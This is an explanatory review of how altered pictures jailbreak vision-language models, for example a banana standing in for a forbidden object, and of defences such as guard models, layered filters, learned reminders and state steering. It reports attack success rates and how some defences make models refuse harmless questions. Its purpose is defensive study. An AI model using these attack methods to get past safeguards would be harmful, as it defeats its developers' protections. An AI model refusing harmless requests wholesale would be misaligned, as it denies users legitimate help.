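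On a simpler version of the task that counted borderline cases as safe, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for the highest model score at 74.6, while people scored 91. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers compared each person's label with a majority vote that included it. The models also predate the best systems of late 2026. The gap between overt harm and harm that emerges only from a combination appeared in every model for which the study gives this breakdown, so it is probably not specific to one developer's training.

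### Can a model judge a request harmful and still help?

A model could complete the first three steps and fail only at refusing. The best evidence that judging harm and refusing are separate comes from text models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared a model's internal state at the last word of the user's request with its state at the end of the input, after the markers that close the user's turn. The states at the earlier point grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the later point grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

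The study then tested the two directions causally by adding each one when it asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. The harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No", which was correct, to "Certainly", while the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a direction that merely triggered refusals would have pushed the model towards "No". The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is itself a typical refusal word and the push may have favoured it regardless of the model's judgement.

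Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, which indicates that the model recognized the harm but failed to refuse. For altered pictures, Azulay and colleagues measured only a refusal direction, so their results can't show whether the model judged the hidden subject harmful. Measuring the harmfulness signal as well would be a fairly simple extension of their work.

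### Information that a model sees but doesn't express

A refusal can also hide what a model has seen. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three vision-language models harmless questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain when the answer was uncertain or not visible. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B declined to answer 32% of the questions in one standard set, though it had answered all of them without the instruction.

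One test of whether the picture still mattered compared the score of the first word of the model's response with a clear picture and with a corrupted one. The picture affected the score even when the model abstained. In those cases the first word was part of the abstention, so the test shows that the picture influenced the decision not to answer, but not that the model knew the answer.

Their intervention is more informative. They calculated a direction that separated abstentions from answers and subtracted it from the model's state:

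| Question set | Abstentions (%) | Correct answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | 32 → 9 | 63 → 81 | 5 → 10 |
| GQA | 28 → 5 | 53 → 63 | 19 → 32 |
| POPE | 56 → 1 | 41 → 68 | 3 → 33 |

On VQA-v2, a set of open questions about everyday pictures, correct answers rose by 18 percentage points and wrong ones by 5, so Qwen3-VL-8B evidently had the information to answer most of the questions it had declined. On POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, about what guessing would produce. Many of the model's abstentions therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty.

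These cases did not involve refusals of harmful requests, and the internal process may differ. But they show that a model's answer does not fully reveal what it has extracted from a picture. The same caution applies when a model refuses an altered picture.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, make the related point that a refusal doesn't show that the model recognized the reason for it. They gave three models harmless questions that the pictures couldn't answer. Adding a general instruction to refuse anything the model should not answer, without saying what that was, raised refusals by 18 to 41 percentage points. The pictures and questions were the same, so the models had no new evidence that the questions were unanswerable.

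A model may refuse to discuss X because it identified the missing object as a forbidden racket, because it failed to identify any object, or because the puzzle itself triggered the refusal. Asking it separately to name the missing object would show whether it had identified the racket. Also asking whether it may discuss that object could distinguish a model that didn't recognize the object as forbidden from one that recognized this but helped anyway. However, the question about permission might make the model more cautious than usual.

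## What protects against these attacks, and what does it cost?

Developers can check what a user sends, change how the model responds to it, or check the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine several of these defences. Each defence can also block harmless requests or worsen the answers to them, so a low attack success rate alone doesn't justify using it.

### Checks on the input

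A guard model is a separate classifier that checks another model's input or output. Some guards check only pictures. Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card* describes one with 4 billion parameters that gives a picture a safety label for each policy. Google's developer blog post *Safer and Multimodal* recommends it as an input filter for vision-language models. The post reports scores on an internal benchmark at the setting that worked best, so results on real users' pictures may be somewhat worse.

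This kind of guard suits attacks that show their subject openly. If rackets were forbidden, the guard would still pass the picture of the tennis player holding a banana, and a filter on the typed text would pass the question about X.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* is a guard that can judge a picture and its text together. To catch the banana picture, such a guard would have to infer the racket from the court and the swing, as the attacked model does, and then recognize it as forbidden. This is hard for a guard because developers usually keep guards small to limit delay and cost. Even leading models did poorly in Apple's test of pictures and text that were dangerous only in combination. If the guard is worse at such inferences than the model it protects, it will let through forbidden requests that the model can interpret.

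### Checks on the answer

Checking the answer avoids most of this problem, because useful help with a racket has to describe it in words, however the user asked.

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a very small guard model, on answers to the picture code. It flagged most answers that gave full help and rarely flagged refusals. They attribute the misses partly to the guard's size and partly to their own grading, which may have counted some harmless answers as full help.

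This is encouraging for such a small model. Azulay and colleagues write that guards of this kind "can effectively mitigate these attacks", but they tested the guard against only one of their four attacks. In that test, the models wrote out the decoded request before answering, which probably made harmful answers easier to recognize.

The test shows even less about false alarms. The published comparison covers only refusals and full help, not partial help or misunderstandings, and it includes no answers to ordinary questions. A refusal is about the safest text a model can write, so a guard that rarely flags refusals might still interrupt many harmless conversations. The researchers also counted an answer as flagged if the guard labelled it either "unsafe" or "controversial". Blocking both categories would catch more harm than blocking only "unsafe" answers, but it would probably also block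 more legitimate answers.

Misinformation may be especially hard for an output check to catch, and it accounted for most of the picture code's successes against GPT-5.2. A persuasive false article can look much like a true one, so a guard that checks only the article may be unable to tell them apart.

Larger classifiers can probably do better. Azulay and colleagues cite Constitutional Classifiers, a system Anthropic introduced in 2025 after thousands of hours of attempts to break it, as evidence that classifiers can detect unsafe answers accurately. They expect this to hold whatever form the request takes, but they did not test that system on their own attacks.

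Classifiers can block legitimate requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable at cybersecurity, and that it expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses. They cause fewer false alarms than Claude Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic reduces this problem for some specialists by offering vetted people and organizations the same model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.1.

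An output guard can check the complete answer, which delays the response, or check the text as the model writes it, which may let the user see part of a harmful answer before the guard stops it. Because the guard is separate from the model, someone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

### Several checks at once

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures for its image generator, a related system. The generator produces pictures instead of answering questions about them, but users can upload pictures for it to edit, and the harm may again come from the combination of picture and text.

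OpenAI's *System Card* (April 2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a check on the request and a second model that reviews uploaded pictures, text and the finished image. To measure these checks, OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules. A grading model judged each image ten times, and the consensus determined which images broke the rules. OpenAI then counted how many of those images each check would have caught. It tested a standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the system reasons before generating an image.

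| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the check on the prompt | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by the check on the image | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed images, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In both modes, the check on the image caught more than the check on the prompt. Using both was clearly better than using either alone. If the two checks failed independently in standard mode, both would miss

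(1 − 0.873) × (1 − 0.772) ≈ 2.9%

of the rule-breaking images. The actual figure was 3.9%. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 12.0%, against an actual 12.5%. A request that got past one check was therefore only slightly more likely than usual to get past the other, which is why two imperfect filters worked well together.

The checks appear much weaker in thinking mode, yet the final share of rule-breaking images was almost the same in both modes. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, so fewer rule-breaking images reached the checks. Those that did were probably harder to recognize. A filter's catch rate therefore depends on which requests the model has already refused or made safe.

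In September, OpenAI added a monitor that analyses uploaded pictures and the user's prompt together to detect malicious edits. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the two new versions of the image generator showed a rule-breaking image in 1.09% and 1.41% of adversarial tests, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI had also changed other parts of the system, so the figures are weak evidence that the monitor works.

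They also don't show how well it handles uploaded pictures, because OpenAI groups "image-based requests" with religious figures, jailbreak attempts and other leftover cases. Neither card gives the share of harmless requests that the checks blocked, so a system that blocked far too much could have produced the same catch rates.

### Safety training with pictures

Filters leave the model unchanged. Azulay and colleagues recommend adding picture-based jailbreaks to safety training and writing safety principles specifically for vision. This is the most direct remedy if models fail because their refusal examples were mostly text. It also protects people who use the model without a filter. The VLSBench results, which favoured training on both pictures and text, support this approach.

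How much a model learns from such examples varies a lot. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to answer questions on permitted school subjects and refuse the rest. The topics were harmless, so the study tested whether a model can learn a boundary, not whether it can recognize danger. In one comparison, four open models refused between 25.5% and 90.5% of the off-limits questions after light extra training.

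The training examples also need to include harmless requests with odd pictures. Otherwise the model could learn to refuse whenever an object is out of place and still do well on a test of object replacement.

A developer also needs to test the model on attacks left out of its training. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against attackers that differed considerably from those used in training and could adapt over several turns of a conversation. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. OpenAI doesn't mention images in its description of the test, so the result is only indirect evidence about attacks that use altered images.

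### Written and learned reminders

A less demanding option is to remind the model to be careful. AdaShield, a method from 2024, adds written instructions to the user's request. In one version, they tell the model to check the picture and the text for harm step by step before answering. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions on its claude.ai website improved how the commercial model Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

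Models don't always follow such instructions. When Yang and colleagues told the same four open models in writing which questions to refuse, the models refused at most 2.5% of those questions, as judged by human graders.

Tang and colleagues built a reminder from four trained vectors that don't correspond to any words. During training, they gave the model the beginning of a harmful answer, inserted the vectors, and adjusted them until the model switched to a refusal. They also trained the vectors on harmless answers, which the model had to continue normally.

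The reminder appears only when a detector finds signs of trouble. After every 16 tokens, the detector takes the model's internal state h and calculates the probability that the conversation is harmful,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))),

where w and b are learned weights. If p is above 0.9, the system inserts the reminder into the unfinished answer. This is a sensible response to the problem of late refusals, since the model gets repeated chances to stop before it has given much help.

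The table shows results on the FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and VLSafe benchmarks for two of the three models tested. "Learned prefix" is a rival method that puts learned vectors before the request and leaves them there throughout.

| Model and defence | Success on benchmarks (%) | Success of pixel attacks (%) | Harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, none | 76 | 94 | <1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, AdaShield | 51 | 92 | 29 |
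| LLaVA-1.5, learned prefix | 4 | 62 | 3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, learned reminder | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL, none | 20 | 95 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL, AdaShield | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Qwen2-VL, learned prefix | <1 | 53 | 17 |
| Qwen2-VL, learned reminder | <1 | 8 | 5 |

The learned prefix and the learned reminder look equally good on the benchmarks, but the prefix has two problems that those results don't show. It was much less effective than the reminder against pixel attacks, which neither method had trained on, and 62% of these attacks still succeeded on LLaVA. The prefix also reduced Qwen2-VL's score on a test of general ability from 59.0 to 31.3. Tang and colleagues suspect this happened because the prefix was fitted too closely to a small training set.

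The written reminder, AdaShield, caused the most refusals of harmless questions. On MiniGPTv2, the third model, it reduced the attacks' success rate on the benchmarks from 18% to zero, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless questions from 12% to 76%. Much of the apparent safety therefore came from the model refusing most questions, whether or not they were harmful.

The learned reminder was much less disruptive, though it still lowered Qwen2-VL's general score from 59.0 to 55.8 and slowed the three models by 9–11%. Tang and colleagues didn't test it against object replacement or text replacement. It might help, because in the published examples of those attacks the model names the hidden subject early in its answer, which could trigger the detector.

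### Correcting the model's internal state

Wei and colleagues built a defence on their finding that pictures can push a model's internal state in a direction associated with jailbreaks. The size of the push is s, and d is the direction, scaled to length 1. The defence measures what fraction of the picture's total effect lies along d. If that fraction is above 0.2, the defence removes the push from the state h just before the answer begins:

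h′ = h − s · d.

If a picture moves the state by 10 units and 4 of these lie along d, the fraction is 0.4, so the defence subtracts those 4 units and keeps the rest of the picture's effect. If only half a unit lay along d, the fraction would be 0.05 and the defence would subtract nothing. In practice, the fraction tended to be above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless questions.

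The researchers compared this method with four others on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first column of results covers openly harmful requests with a related picture and a printed keyword. The second covers requests in which the typed text was harmless and only the picture conveyed the subject.

| Defence | Success, harmful text (%) | Success, harm only in picture (%) | Science questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
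| None | 84.9 | 67.0 | 64.0 |
| AdaShield (written reminder) | 29.0 | 35.2 | 39.5 |
| ECSO (replaces the picture with a caption) | 31.6 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| ShiftDC (corrects the internal state) | 72.9 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| CMRM (corrects the internal state) | 74.5 | 52.6 | 45.2 |
| Removing the jailbreak-related shift | 12.4 | 35.3 | 64.0 |

The new method worked best on openly harmful requests and didn't reduce accuracy on the science questions. Removing an equally large push in a random direction had almost no effect, leaving the attack success rate at 84.2%, so the choice of direction matters.

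The comparison is somewhat unfair to ECSO. That method normally replaces the picture with a caption only if the model rates its own answer as unsafe. Wei and colleagues left out this check, so they replaced the picture in every question, including the harmless ones. Captioning also seems unsuited to defending against object replacement, since an accurate caption of the tennis picture would describe a player with a banana.

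The test in the second column is the closest of these to an attack with an altered picture. On that test, the new method did no better than a written reminder on LLaVA. It did much better on ShareGPT4V, where it reduced the attack success rate from 66.8% to 9.2%, and on InternVL, where it reduced the rate from 67.7% to 3.6%. But these pictures still showed or named their subject. It is unclear whether the method would help when the subject is only implied, because if a model doesn't recognize an inferred racket as forbidden, there may be no refusal for the method to restore.

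Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked. The attacker could alter a quarter of each picture and had full access to the protected model. On 100 requests, the attack succeeded 79 times without the defence and 12 times with it. Attacks designed around the defence succeeded at most 14 times. That is a good result, but it comes from one type of attack on one older model, and a more inventive attacker might do better.

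Newer models are less vulnerable to begin with, so the method helps them less. Without any defence, attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded only 2.4% of the time on the first test. The method lowered this to 0.9%, but accuracy on science questions fell from 86.8% to 85.3%. The defence also needs access to the model's internal state, which users of a commercial service don't have. The largest model tested had 19 billion parameters.

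Any method that pushes a model towards refusing needs a good rule for when to act. Yang and colleagues showed this by removing the part of their system that decides whether to intervene. Without it, the model refused 95% of the off-limits questions but also 97% of the permitted ones. With it, the model still refused 95% of the off-limits questions but only 0.5% of the permitted ones. The training and test questions came from the same sets, so the rule may be less accurate on unfamiliar questions.

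### How many harmless requests does a defence stop?

Wei and colleagues checked for side effects mainly with tests of general ability, and the harmless questions in Tang and colleagues' study seem to come from such a test too. Such tests can miss over-refusal. MOSSBench, a 2024 benchmark, is better suited to finding it because it collects harmless image-and-text requests that a cautious model might refuse.

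Even a low rate of false alarms matters because most requests are harmless. Tang and colleagues tested their detector on 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests. On LLaVA, it caught 98.5% of the harmful ones, and 87.8% of the requests it flagged were harmful. This implies it flagged about 55 of the 400 harmless requests, or 14%.

In a real service, perhaps one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, the same detector would flag about 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 13,700 of the harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. A service that refused every flagged request would be almost unusable.

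The learned reminder avoids this because an alarm only prompts the model to reconsider. LLaVA refused 2% of the harmless questions in the main test, far below the detector's false-alarm rate, although the two sets of questions may differ. So an imperfect detector can still be useful if an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. A slower, more capable monitor could also do the second check by reading the picture, the request and the answer together. Most users would not have to wait for this monitor, but it would not check any request that the first detector missed.

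### What the developers' own tests cover

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for its August update, gives the following rates for GPT-5.6 Sol on harmful requests that combine text and pictures.

| Subject | Answers that were not unsafe (%) |
|---|---|
| Hate | 98.6 |
| Erotic content | 98.6 |
| Extremism | 95.0 |
| Self-harm | 92.3 |

The results were about the same as the previous model's. They are useful as a regular check, but OpenAI's table has no rows for misinformation, illegal activities or cybercrime, the subjects where object replacement worked best.

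GPT-6 Astra, released in September, generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on picture tests, and OpenAI reports that a decline in the hate category was not statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't mention altered pictures when describing either model's picture tests, and it doesn't mention pictures at all when describing the jailbreak tests.

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The card's table of contents has separate entries for child safety, mental health and long conversations, but none for harmful requests with pictures. Its only entry for multimodal tests is in the chapter on capabilities. The general tests may still include pictures.

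The companies may test altered pictures privately. If so, they could publish how often the attacks succeed and how often their models refuse matching harmless pictures, without releasing the pictures or prompts.
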